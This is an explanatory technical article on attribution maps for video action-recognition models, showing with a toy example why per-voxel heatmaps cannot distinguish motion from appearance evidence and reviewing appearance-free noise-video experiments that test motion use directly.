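# Why frame-by-frame attribution maps hide motion evidence in video models, and the alternatives

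## How attribution maps are made and shown for video

An attribution map gives each part of a model's input a score for how much it contributed to one of the model's outputs. This score is called the part's relevance. For a photograph that a neural network labels "rooster", the parts are pixels, and researchers usually overlay the scores on the photograph as a heatmap, with red for high relevance. Researchers developed most attribution methods for still images and then applied them to video with few changes. The video model is typically an action recogniser, which takes a short clip and returns a score for each action on a fixed list, such as "sit-up" or "open door".

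### Clips, and the models that classify them

A video clip is a block of numbers with T frames, each H pixels high and W pixels wide, and three colour values per pixel. A voxel is one pixel position in one frame. C3D, a network used in much of the early work, takes 16 frames at a time. At 121 by 121 pixels per frame, that makes 234,256 voxels, and a full attribution map gives each voxel a single score rather than scoring its colours separately. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) adds the three colour channels together to get the contribution of the whole pixel.

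A single frame can carry appearance evidence such as shape, colour, texture and scene. Motion evidence lies only in how content changes between frames, so a model must combine frames somewhere to use it. Three designs for doing this are common.

A convolutional network slides small grids of learned weights, called kernels, over an image and records how well each patch matches each kernel. In a 3D convolutional network, each kernel spans several neighbouring frames and also slides across the frames, so it can respond to moving edges as well as still ones. Deeper layers combine these responses, so they cover more of the clip.

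Two-stream networks receive motion as an input in the form of optical flow, an estimate of how far and in which direction each pixel moves between two frames. An algorithm finds each pixel's horizontal and vertical shift by matching brightness patterns across the frames. It therefore measures apparent movement, missing a blank wall that slides past because there is no pattern to match, and counting a passing shadow as motion. In the design that Hiley, Preece and Hicks (2019) describe in *Explainable Deep Learning for Video Recognition Tasks*, one network takes ordinary colour images, a second takes a stack of flow fields, and the model merges their decisions.

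Video transformers cut a clip into patches, often a few frames deep, and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each token with a weighted mix of other tokens, so a patch in frame 2 can draw directly on one in frame 14. Some designs save computation by mixing tokens within each frame first and then across time.

### Four ways to compute a map

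The simplest attribution map uses the gradient, which measures how fast the model's output changes when one input value changes a little. This method, called sensitivity analysis, can give high scores to pixels that are not evidence for the output. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek, Wiegand and Müller, 2017) gives the example of a rooster half hidden by yellow flowers. The flowers score high because changing their pixels could uncover more of the rooster.

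Gradients can also vanish where they matter. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable function that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit for an output that it alone produced. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ (an input that stands for "no information", such as a black image) to the actual input x:

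$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so x's score is 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change in F. In general, the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are enough. The straight line is a defensible choice, but other paths also satisfy completeness. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that symmetry, the equal treatment of interchangeable inputs, is the only axiom they may violate.

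Shapley values, from game theory, are another way to assign credit. A player's Shapley value is the average increase in the group's total when that player joins, across all possible orders of joining. In attribution, the players are parts of the input, and a part that has not yet joined keeps its baseline value.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree when an output depends on inputs jointly. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of zero and an input of x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, which sets the minimum, while the Shapley calculation gives each variable half. They concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". Their practical objection to Shapley values is the amount of computation required. A 100 by 100 image has 10,000 pixels, so there are 10,000 factorial possible orderings, and even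 one sampled ordering takes 10,000 runs of the network.

**Class activation maps.** These work from a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. In the method of Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, the starting point is the last convolutional layer, which holds a set of feature maps $A^k$, each a grid of one kernel's responses. The method averages the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over each grid of Z positions to get a weight, then adds the grids up with those weights and sets negative totals to zero:

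$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The resulting map separates classes well (a "cat" map leaves out the dog in the same picture), but it is coarse. In the image network VGG, it has 14 by 14 cells, which software then stretches to the size of the picture. For a 3D network, the sums also run over time, and the map is coarse in time too. C3D's last convolutional layer has two time positions for a 16-frame clip, so 16 heatmaps made from that layer are interpolated from two.

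**Relevance propagation.** Here the output score itself travels backwards through the network, layer by layer, and each neuron divides what it receives among the neurons that fed it. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, define the family by a conservation law: the relevance in every layer adds up to the same total, the output f(x). In their basic rule, neuron i receives from neuron k the share

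$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron i and $w_{ik}$ the weight of its connection to k. If k holds 8 units of relevance and two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its activation, they receive 6 and 2. Positive relevance at a pixel counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it.

Deep Taylor decomposition, the most common variant in the video literature, derives such rules rather than assuming them. It approximates each neuron's relevance with a first-order Taylor expansion around a nearby "root point", where that relevance would be zero. Each term of the expansion gives one input's share of the relevance. In hidden layers whose activations are never negative, this means dividing relevance in proportion to the positive contributions alone.

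Conservation is a weak guarantee. Montavon and colleagues themselves point out that a map with the same score on every pixel conserves relevance, and so does a map that puts all the relevance on the first pixel. Sundararajan and colleagues also object that relevance propagation can produce different maps for two networks that compute the same function.

The last approach, **perturbation**, changes the input and measures the effect on the output. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) multiplies an image by thousands of random masks, runs the model on each masked copy, and scores each pixel by the average class probability over the masks that left it visible. It draws each mask on a small grid and enlarges it smoothly, partly because switching single pixels on and off can change a classifier's output without meaningfully changing the image. The method needs no access to the model's internals.

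Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for one good mask by optimisation. With m = 1 where a pixel stays and m = 0 where it goes, their "deletion game" solves

$$m^* = \arg\min_m\; \lambda\,\lVert 1 - m\rVert_1 + f_c\big(\Phi(x_0; m)\big)$$

The second term is the score of class c after the edit Φ, and the first adds a penalty λ for every pixel removed, so the solution is a small region whose removal sharply lowers the score. The opposite version, a "preservation game", finds the smallest region that is enough to keep the score high. The result depends heavily on what replaces the deleted pixels. Fong and Vedaldi tried a constant colour, noise and blur, and found that an unconstrained search exploits quirks of the network. In one example, the mask produced structured swirls along the rim of a cup without removing the cup.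 They counter this with random jitter, a penalty on jagged masks and a low-resolution grid.

### Scoring a map

Researchers need a way to compare these methods that does not reward a map merely for matching human expectations. A network may well recognise a car by the road, and a map that correctly highlights the road would score poorly against a hand-drawn box around the car. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore proposed two automatic tests. The deletion test removes pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and plots the model's confidence as they are removed. The insertion test starts from a degraded image and restores pixels in the same order. The area under each curve (AUC) is the model's average confidence during the test, so a good map has a low deletion AUC and a high insertion AUC. For video, the ranking covers voxels or whole frames.

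*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets a deletion AUC of 0.27 for an albatross photograph to mean that roughly 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier stops recognizing the bird. This interpretation is exact only if confidence stays at 1 and then drops abruptly to 0. A gradual decline can give the same area under the curve.

Insertion and deletion tests share a problem with perturbation methods, because something has to replace the hidden pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if the restored pixels happen to form an oval on a plain canvas, the classifier may report a balloon, so they start insertion from a blurred image. For deletion they use a constant colour, since a good classifier can fill in small blurred patches from their surroundings. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a drop in confidence may only mean that the network never saw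 such an altered image in training. They found no empirical test that could distinguish this from a bad map or a fault in the model.

### Putting the map on screen

An attribution map for a video has as many dimensions as the clip, which is more than the two a page can show. The basic ways to display these maps go back to a handful of papers from 2017 to 2019, nearly all about short clips and convolutional networks or older classifiers.

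The simplest display is a row of frames with a heatmap on each. *Understanding Patch-Based Learning by Explaining Predictions* (Anders, Montavon and colleagues, 2018) used this format to show deep Taylor decomposition of C3D's predictions on Sports-1M, a collection of about a million YouTube sports videos. In a clip that the network classed as "Tumbling", relevance was concentrated on the athlete's hands, especially where they touched the trampoline, while the trees in the background had low relevance. A row shows exactly where each score falls and lets readers compare moments side by side. It usually omits frames to fit the page. For example, *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions* (Hiley, Taylor and colleagues, 2019) prints frames 1, 6, 10 and 16 of a 16-frame pull-up clip. Readers must also work out which heatmap patch in one frame corresponds to which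 in the next.

Playing the heatmapped frames as an animation restores the missing frames and makes it easy to follow a region from one frame to the next. But the viewer can no longer compare frames side by side, because each one replaces the last. The movement on screen also comes from the footage and would be there whatever the attribution scores were. Hiley, Taylor and colleagues object that, with either stills or animation, a viewer cannot tell whether a region scored highly because of its appearance or its movement.

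A third display is meant to show the whole clip at once. In *Saliency Tubes*, Stergiou, Kapidis and colleagues (2019) take the activation maps of a 3D network's last convolutional layer, multiply each by its weight for the chosen class, discard those whose weight falls below a threshold, and sum the rest. They enlarge the sum to the size of the clip with spline interpolation, then lay it over the 16 input frames or stagger the frames as a translucent stack, in which the highlighted region forms a tube through time. The tube shows in one picture where a region starts, drifts and ends. It loses fine detail, as any map from the last layer does, and omits every feature under the threshold. In the stack, the nearer frames also partly cover the ones behind.

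Stergiou and colleagues drew fairly strong conclusions from their tubes. In a tai chi clip, activation was high during a backward step and a left-hand movement but not during the forward step between them. In a kitchen clip labelled "open door", activation began on the moving hand, shifted to the door once it swung, and stayed high where the door had been after it left the picture. They also compared a 2D network, which processes frames separately, with a 3D network on a clip of someone stirring. The 2D network's map showed heat in every frame, while the 3D network's showed heat only in the frames with movement. They took this as confirmation that 3D convolutions learn motion. However, the evidence is a few hand-picked clips, and the two networks differed in architecture and pretraining as well as kernel shape. The overlap between heat and movement suggests that the 3D network uses motion,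 but they did not test whether removing the movement lowered the class score.

The fourth display gives up space altogether. Srinivasan, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable human action recognition in compressed domain*, applied relevance propagation to an action classifier and reported that in many videos a few frames supplied most of the relevance. Their way of showing this is a curve of total relevance per frame. In the notation of Anders and colleagues, who used the same kind of sum a year later, the relevance of frame t and its share of the total are

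$$R_t = \sum_p R_{p,t}, \qquad P_t = \frac{R_t}{\sum_{t'} R_{t'}}$$

where p runs over the pixels of the frame. Samek and colleagues describe the curve for a "sit-up" clip: it rises in the frames where the person moves up or down. The curve keeps timing and makes long clips easy to scan. It drops location, and positive and negative scores within a frame can cancel.

The sit-up curve showed motion evidence because the classifier's only input was motion vectors, the block-by-block displacements stored in compressed video files. It received no pixels, so a peak could not have come from the appearance of the gym mat. For a model that takes pixels, the same kind of curve measures only temporal importance, meaning how much a moment affects the output for whatever reason.

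Even these curves need careful interpretation. Anders and colleagues averaged them over 1,000 test videos and found a "border effect", in which C3D's relevance is concentrated at the two ends of the 16-frame snippet. Their fitted curve works out to roughly 9% of the relevance on each end frame and about 4% on frames in the middle. An even split would give each frame 6.25%. An untrained copy of the network showed the reverse pattern, so the effect came from training. Feeding the network every second frame, so that the snippet covered more time, weakened the effect and raised top-five accuracy from 60% to about 61%. When they repeated a single frame 16 times, the border effect was strong. Because those frames were identical, the peaks at the ends can only reflect a frame's position in the snippet.

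## Why one score per pixel cannot identify motion

A 3D convolutional network takes a clip as one block of voxels, and deep Taylor decomposition returns a block of scores of the same size. People view that block one frame at a time. Hiley and colleagues argued in 2019 that this is why viewers cannot tell whether a region matters for its shape and colour or for its relation to similar regions in neighbouring frames.

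Their own clips show the problem. They fine-tuned C3D to 75% validation accuracy on UCF-101, a dataset of short human activity videos, and explained its prediction for a clip of a man doing pull-ups. The map gave some relevance to every object in the scene and the most to edges. In the map for a second clip, of a tennis serve, the ball and the player's upper body hardly stood out from the lawn and the building behind them.

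Yet removing the movement from the pull-up clip changed the network's decision. Hiley and colleagues made frozen clips, each repeating a single frame to keep appearance but remove motion. The network predicted wall push-ups from frame 1, a golf swing from frame 6, and a clean and jerk from frames 10 and 16. A viewer could not have worked out from the original map that the decision depended on motion. Some of the change may have occurred because the network was not trained on frozen clips. Hiley, Preece and colleagues (2020) raise this objection to the earlier work in *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models*.

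### Display loss and attribution loss

The 2019 diagnosis covers two separate losses, and they need different remedies.

Display loss happens on the screen. Cutting the block into frames hides the links between them, and the viewer has to reconstruct them.

Attribution loss happens earlier, while the method computes the map. Each voxel gets one number that combines every reason the voxel mattered. Hiley and colleagues write that the method marks a voxel "on the basis of its combined spatio-temporal relevance". They trace the mixing to the network itself. Most kernels in a 3D network respond partly to spatial patterns and partly to change over time, so the network has no separate motion channel whose relevance a method could measure.

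Animations and translucent 3D stacks restore the connection between neighbouring frames that is lost when each frame is shown separately. A stack also makes speed visible, because a moving object leaves a slanted trace in it. *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation* (Clark and Fitzgerald, 2024), a review of how animals detect movement, similarly describes motion as an orientation in a plot of brightness over space and time. But neither display changes the scores. If a voxel's score of 0.5 could have come from its colour or its movement, the score is just as ambiguous when the frames play in sequence.

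### Two models with the same map

A small example isolates the attribution loss. It is artificial, built for this explanation, and describes no real network.

Take a clip of two frames, each a row of five pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A white dot is at pixel 2 in frame 1 and at pixel 3 in frame 2, and everything else is black. Write $x_1[p]$ and $x_2[p]$ for the values at pixel p in the two frames. Two models score the clip:

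$$A(x) = \tfrac12 \max_p x_1[p] + \tfrac12 \max_p x_2[p], \qquad B(x) = \sum_{p=1}^{4} x_1[p]\,x_2[p+1]$$

Model A scores the presence of a dot and ignores where it is. Model B scores a step of one pixel to the right.

Both models output 1. In A, the maximum of each frame is 1, so the output is ½ + ½. In B, only one of the four products in the sum is non-zero, the one at p = 2, where x₁[2] × x₂[3] = 1 × 1.

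We now compute integrated gradients from a black baseline. Along the straight line from the black clip to the real one, the two dot pixels share the value α, which rises from 0 to 1, so each dot pixel's score is its average gradient along the line. The other eight pixels stay at their baseline value of 0, so they score 0.

For Model A, the dot is the brightest pixel in its frame at every α above 0. Brightening it slightly raises the output by half as much, so the gradient is always ½. For Model B, the only active product is x₁[2] × x₂[3]. Its gradient with respect to one dot is the current value of the other dot, which is α. So for either dot pixel

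$$\mathrm{IG}^{A} = \int_0^1 \tfrac12\, d\alpha = \tfrac12, \qquad \mathrm{IG}^{B} = \int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = \tfrac12$$

Each map has 0.5 at pixel 2 of frame 1, 0.5 at pixel 3 of frame 2 and 0 elsewhere. The scores in each map sum to 1, as completeness requires.

The models themselves are easy to tell apart by repeating frame 1, so that the dot stays at pixel 2. Model A still outputs 1 because each frame contains a dot. Model B's output drops to 0 because it multiplies the dot in frame 1 by the empty pixel 3 in frame 2 (1 × 0), and the empty pixel 1 in frame 1 by the dot in frame 2 (0 × 1).

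A better display cannot recover the information lost in attribution, because a display is made only from the map and the clip. Here both are identical for the two models, so any row of frames, animation or 3D stack made from them will also be identical.

Shapley values and relevance propagation also produce matching maps for the two models. To compute Shapley values, we again use black for missing pixels. In Model A, each dot contributes ½ whether it is added first or second. In Model B, the first dot added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each dot averages ½ over the two orders. Relevance propagation has rules for weighted sums, so we replace each product in Model B with a threshold unit, ReLU(x₁[p] + x₂[p+1] − 1), which gives the same outputs on these clips. Both dots contribute 1 to the unit's sum, so the basic rule gives each of them half the relevance. In Model A, each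 maximum passes its half of the relevance to the brightest pixel, which is the dot.

Multiplying the gradient by the input value gives each dot a score of ½ in A and 1 in B. A viewer who added up B's scores would get 2, although B's output is only 1. But if each heatmap's colours are scaled to its highest score, the two maps look the same.

### Motion is a relation between voxels

The example works because a single voxel, meaning one pixel in one frame, cannot show motion. Its value is a brightness, which indicates movement only in combination with a value at a different position in another frame.

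Simply adding up evidence from separate frames cannot capture this. Suppose a model scores frame 1 with some function g and frame 2 with some function h, as complicated as one likes, and adds the results. Write S(2,3) for its score when the dot is at pixel 2 and then at pixel 3. Then

$$S(2,3) + S(3,2) = S(2,2) + S(3,3)$$

because both sides are equal to g(2) + g(3) + h(2) + h(3). A detector of rightward steps should output 1 and 0 for the two clips on the left, and 0 and 0 for the two frozen clips on the right. No choice of g and h makes 1 equal 0. A motion detector therefore has to combine frames in some way other than addition.

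Vision scientists have long known that one photoreceptor registers changes in light but cannot signal their direction, as Groschner, Malis and colleagues (2022) explain in *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron*. In the classic Hassenstein–Reichardt model of insect vision, a detector delays the signal from one photoreceptor and multiplies it by the signal from its neighbour. Model B is a simplified version of that detector. Groschner and colleagues found a close biological counterpart in fruit flies. When they silenced a receptor needed for the multiplication-like step, the motion-sensitive cells became less selective. Their response to edges moving 60° off the preferred direction rose from about 73% to about 90% of their response in the preferred direction. Clark and Fitzgerald explain more generally that if one expands a motion detector as a series of terms in the input,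 the constant and linear terms cannot distinguish directions, and the quadratic term is the first that can.

Statisticians call this kind of combination an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) points out that measuring the influence of x₁ on a function of x₁ and x₂ requires either fixing x₂ or averaging over it. In Model B, the dot in frame 1 adds 1 to the output if the dot in frame 2 is in place and 0 if that dot is missing, so neither number is the first dot's own contribution.

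An attribution map still has to score each pixel separately, so each method handles interactions by convention. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, rewrote fourteen methods as rules for dividing the terms of a Taylor expansion among the inputs. Integrated gradients divides an interaction term according to its exponents, so for x₁²x₂ it gives two-thirds to x₁ and one-third to x₂. The Shapley value divides every interaction equally among its members, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) also notes. For a plain product like the one in Model B, both rules give half to each factor. Gradient times input, Grad-CAM and the removal of one pixel at a time leave out interaction terms, at least in part. None of these methods shows the relation itself on the map. When Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients, they wrote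 that they had not addressed interactions between input features.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) measures how often equal scores hide different behaviour in models of tabular data, such as insurance records. The method compares a feature's effect on its own with its effect when the other features are present. In the two-dot clip, with black as the background, the second dot has an effect of ½ under Model A, whether or not the first dot is present. Under Model B, it has an effect of 0 alone and 1 with the first dot, so its effect comes entirely from interaction. On real datasets, 45–57% of feature pairs with nearly identical Shapley-based scores received different labels for how they acted. That figure does not carry over to video, where voxels are far more numerous and neighbouring ones are strongly correlated, but it suggests that equal scores commonly hide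 different behaviour outside toy examples.

### What would tell the models apart

One remedy is to score pairs of voxels. Integrated Hessians, an extension of integrated gradients, does this using second derivatives. The formula in *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) gives Model B's product a pair score of ½ and leaves ¼ for each dot alone. Model A's pair score is 0, so pair scores distinguish the two models. A corrected version in the same paper would assign Model B's whole 1 to the pair. But a video clip has too many pairs to view as a heatmap. The clips that Hiley and colleagues fed to C3D in 2020 have 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels, or 200,704 voxels each, which makes about 20 billion pairs.

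Nor is every interaction between frames motion. Consider a third model, C, that multiplies the two maxima instead of adding them:

$$C(x) = \max_p x_1[p] \times \max_p x_2[p]$$

It requires a dot in both frames but responds the same way whether or not the dot has moved. Along the path from black, its output is α², the same as B's, so its dots also score 0.5 each and its pair score is also 0.5.

| Model | Output on the clip | Integrated gradients, each dot | Output with one dot blacked out | Output with frame 1 repeated |
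|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a dot in either frame | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B: a step to the right | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C: a dot in both frames | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Blacking out a dot shows that B and C depend on both frames jointly. Only the frozen clip distinguishes B, the one model that uses movement, from the other two.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that methods satisfying completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP (a popular form of Shapley attribution), can do no better than random guessing on some questions about a model's behaviour. Linearity here means that the map for a sum of two models is the sum of their maps. Bilodeau and colleagues add that, once the question is well defined, running the model repeatedly on chosen inputs can do better. Someone with only the map would have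 to guess between A, B and C, but running the model on a frozen clip can pick out B at once.

Changing the baseline moves some of that information into the map. If integrated gradients starts from the frozen clip instead of a black one, the dot in frame 2 fades out at pixel 2 while it brightens at pixel 3. Model B's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, and the new dot at pixel 3 gets the full score of 1. In Model A, the brighter pixel sets the maximum. Pixel 2 is brighter for the first half of the path and pixel 3 for the second, so pixel 3 scores +¼ and pixel 2, which is losing brightness, scores −¼. The scores now total 1 for B and 0 for A, which are the correct effects of the movement on each output.

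The location is still misleading. Model B's map assigns no attribution to the dot in frame 1 because that dot is the same in the baseline and the clip, even though the step depends on it just as much. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that researchers should report a map together with its baseline. For video, a black baseline compares the clip with no content, while a frozen baseline compares it with the same content standing still.

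Another option is to score something larger than a voxel. *It's a Matter of Time* (2026) applies gradients to point tracks, each of which follows one point through the video and so contains its movement. In a test on hand gestures, the highest-scoring tracks lay close to the hand's skeleton, and on average only five or six tracks per video scored above 0.5. The classifier takes tracks as its input, so colour and texture cannot explain a score, although position still can, because a track records where a point is as well as how it moves. Grouping voxels into tracks would not be enough to identify motion in a model that takes pixels. If the two dots form one track, removing it lowers both A and B from 1 to 0.

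### The plate and the hand

The distinction matters in practice when a classifier is used in new conditions. *Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of a kitchen robot that has to recognise the action "put-down plate". Its classifier might recognise the plate and infer the action from the context, or it might recognise the downward movement and infer the object.

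These two classifiers can have the same accuracy on a test set but fail in different situations. The one that relies on the plate will make mistakes when a hand covers the plate or a similar object, such as a flat lid, replaces it. The one that relies on the movement will make mistakes when someone lowers a different object or sets the plate down along an unusual path.

The remedies also differ. A developer worried about the first classifier would collect clips with hidden plates and look-alikes. For the second, the developer would collect clips that vary in camera angle and frame rate, which Vasu and colleagues point to as the likely weak spots. Either classifier could produce a heatmap that highlights the plate as it descends, so the developer can't use the heatmap to decide which clips to collect.

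The plate is a thought experiment, and a real classifier may well use appearance and movement at once. A single score is then harder to interpret, because one voxel on the plate can contribute through both. Vasu and colleagues make the same criticism of methods that search for a single space-time mask, which marks the voxels to keep across the whole clip. Such a mask is high wherever either the pixel or the frame matters. They instead fit one mask for location and another for time. In 2019, Hiley and colleagues tried to subtract the contribution of appearance from the map.

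### If the heat follows the object

A heatmap that follows a moving object can still be useful, because it shows the viewer where to look. In the two-dot example, the map narrows ten pixels down to the two that matter to both models. Brightening any one of the other eight leaves both outputs at 1, and blacking out either dot lowers both. Heat on a watermark in the corner of the frame would be a valuable warning whether or not the watermark moved.

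The reply does not show that the model uses motion. The heat moves from pixel 2 to pixel 3 under both Model A and Model B, so its movement does not help identify which model produced the map. A detector of shape or colour will have its heat on the object in every frame, so the heat will move with the object.

Researchers still infer motion sensitivity from attribution maps. *A Renaissance of Explicit Motion Information Mining from Transformers for Action Recognition* (2025) presents Grad-CAM maps for two clips that its proposed model classified correctly and a baseline model misclassified. The proposed model's maps had little heat on the first few frames, where almost nothing moved, and more precise heat on the moving objects later. The paper takes this as clear evidence of the model's "motion sensitivity".

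The maps support the claim that the later frames mattered more, and that the objects in them mattered more than the background. But a model that recognised a hand position or the arrangement of objects in those frames could produce the same maps without using movement. The proposed model also succeeded on both clips while its rival failed, so the clips cannot show how often the pattern holds. Repeating one of the later frames and checking whether the class score fell would have tested the use of movement more directly.

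## Controlled videos that separate motion from appearance

A frozen clip keeps appearance and removes motion. Researchers have also built clips that do the reverse, in which every frame on its own is noise and only the changes between frames carry information. If a person or a network names the action in such a clip, the evidence must have been motion, and no heatmap is needed to show it. Vision scientists have used such clips for decades. *Seeing Things in Random-Dot Videos* (Dagès, Lindenbaum and Bruckstein, 2019) describes examples in which people easily see moving outlines that they cannot find in any single frame.

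### Turning a real video into moving noise

Ilic, Pock and Wildes (2022), in *Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?*, applied the idea to all 13,320 videos of UCF-101, the activity dataset that Hiley and colleagues used for their frozen clips. Their Appearance Free Dataset replaces each video with a noise version, which they make in three steps:

1. Fill one frame with noise by giving every pixel an independent random colour.
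2. Estimate the optical flow between each pair of neighbouring frames in the real video, using a network called RAFT.
3. Move the noise pixels by the estimated shifts to get the next noise frame, and repeat until the video ends.

A man doing pull-ups appears as a patch of noise moving up and down in front of other noise, so viewers can see him only while the video is playing.

In the third step, a moving pixel overwrites any pixel it lands on, and values from the first noise frame fill any gaps. Each pixel keeps its exact colour as it moves. Blending neighbouring colours would give smoother motion, but an average of several random colours is greyer than the originals, so a moving body could show up as a dull patch. In early trials, Ilic and colleagues found that blending and other shortcuts left artifacts, which in the worst cases exposed the actor's outline in a single frame.

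To check that no single frame revealed the action, they trained ResNet50, an image classifier, on individual frames from three versions of the dataset. It chose the right action out of 101 for 65.6% of ordinary frames, 29.4% of optical flow images and 1.1% of noise frames, where guessing would get about 1%. So a video can contain motion evidence that no still frame shows. Heatmaps over the noise frames would highlight patches of noise, and a reader could not tell a patch on the man's arm from a patch on the wall.

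### Flow images carry shape

The 29.4% matters for anyone who treats optical flow as a pure motion signal. A flow image usually shows direction and speed as colours. It removes the scene's texture, but an arm moving in front of a still wall has a different colour from the wall, so its outline stays visible. Ilic and colleagues point out that violin playing and knitting are recognisable from their flow images alone.

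The 29.4% may not come entirely from shape. A flow image records real movement between two frames, so the classifier may also have used speed or direction, and the experiment does not separate these from shape. Still, it shows that relevance on a flow input does not necessarily mean the classifier used movement. The same is true of the "sit-up" classifier that received only motion vectors, since the rough outline of the moving person could have influenced it.

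### People and networks trained on noise

Ilic and colleagues showed ten volunteers ordinary and noise versions of videos of five actions: swings, lunges, push-ups, pull-ups and jumping jacks. They chose these actions because an image classifier often confused them with one another. After seeing four labelled examples of each action in each format, the volunteers correctly identified the action in 98.9% of the ordinary videos and 89.8% of the noise videos. The noise videos they most often misidentified typically had sudden, fast camera movement. The volunteers took longer to respond to the noise videos than to the ordinary ones, except for jumping jacks.

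The networks had a harder time, even though Ilic and colleagues trained them on noise videos before testing them on noise videos. A selection of the results, in percent correct:

| Network | Ordinary, 101 actions | Noise, 101 actions | Ordinary, 5 actions | Noise, 5 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (one frame) | 65.6 | 1.1 | 74.2 | 20.1 |
| MViT (transformer) | 82.9 | 39.8 | 95.1 | 22.2 |
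| X3D M (3D convolutional) | 81.5 | 58.2 | 98.8 | 71.5 |
| Fast (3D convolutional, 32 frames) | 50.5 | 45.9 | 71.4 | 65.7 |
| E2S-X3D (colour and flow streams) | 85.7 | 73.9 | 99.4 | 90.8 |
| People | – | – | 98.9 | 89.8 |

Fast is one half of a larger network called SlowFast and is designed to capture timing more than spatial detail. Its accuracy fell by less than five points on the 101-action noise videos, but it was also the least accurate video network on the ordinary ones. Ilic and colleagues designed E2S-X3D, which computes optical flow explicitly. When they gave both of its streams colour video instead, accuracy fell by 10.6 points on ordinary videos and 30.7 points on noise. They concluded that networks do not learn to compute something like optical flow unless their design forces them to.

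These figures are now mostly of historical interest, because the networks are old and most of them went without the usual pretraining on a large video collection. But X3D M still reached 58.2% on a task where guessing gets 1%. This shows that a 3D convolutional network with no flow input can learn to recognise actions from motion alone, although it doesn't show what the network learns when appearance is also available.

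### Recognising noise without practice

Kumar and Giese (2026), in *Appearance-free Action Recognition*, came closer to testing this. They trained people and networks on ordinary videos of the same five actions, then tested them on noise that was new to both.

They also made a second type of noise video, because the first still reveals some shape over time. When the camera doesn't move, neither does the background noise, so the moving body is the only region that changes, and a viewer could recognise the pose from its outline. In the second type, 500 white dots on a black screen follow the optical flow of the real video. Each dot lasts eight frames and then reappears at a random position, so the background flickers and the outline is much harder to pick out.

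The 22 participants averaged 98.9% accuracy on ordinary videos, 84.0% on the dense noise and 78.7% on the dots, where guessing would get 20%. Kumar and Giese had screened out clips that were too easy or too hard, so the exact averages depend partly on that selection. But accuracy was lower on the dots than on the dense noise whichever type people saw first. Shape recovered from motion seems to help a little, but people still do well without most of it.

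Their own network, CG2-X3D, has a colour stream and a flow stream. Before the flow stream reaches its classifier, a "coherence gate" turns down flow that disagrees with its surroundings. For each pixel, the gate takes the directions of flow in the surrounding 9 by 9 window as arrows of length 1, averages them and measures the length of the result:

$$c(\mathbf{x}) = \Big\lVert \frac{1}{81}\sum_{\mathbf{y}\in\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{x})} \mathbf{n}(\mathbf{y}) \Big\rVert$$

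If all 81 arrows point the same way, c is 1. If their directions are random and independent, they mostly cancel, and c is typically about 1/√81, or 0.11. The gate removes flow where c is below 0.3, which suppresses flickering dots but keeps the coherent movement of a limb. It also suppresses very slow movement.

The results after training on ordinary videos alone, rounded to whole percentages, were:

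| | Ordinary | Dense noise | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 84 | 79 |
| MViTv2 (transformer) | 100 | 27 | 21 |
| I3D (3D convolutional) | 95 | 34 | 23 |
| E2S-X3D | 100 | 52 | 42 |
| CG2-X3D, colour stream only | 96 | 25 | 20 |
| CG2-X3D, flow stream only | 77 | 68 | 61 |
| CG2-X3D, both streams, no gate | 96 | 61 | 33 |
| CG2-X3D, complete | 95 | 68 | 64 |

MViTv2 classified every ordinary test video correctly but did little better than guessing on the noise. It may have largely ignored motion in the ordinary videos too, but it could also have used the movement of real edges and textures and still failed on random dots, which it had never seen. CG2-X3D scored 64% on the dots with its coherence gate and 33% without it, although the flow stream was the same in both cases. A network with access to motion can therefore fail this test because flicker contaminates its motion signal.

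### SpookyBench and newer models

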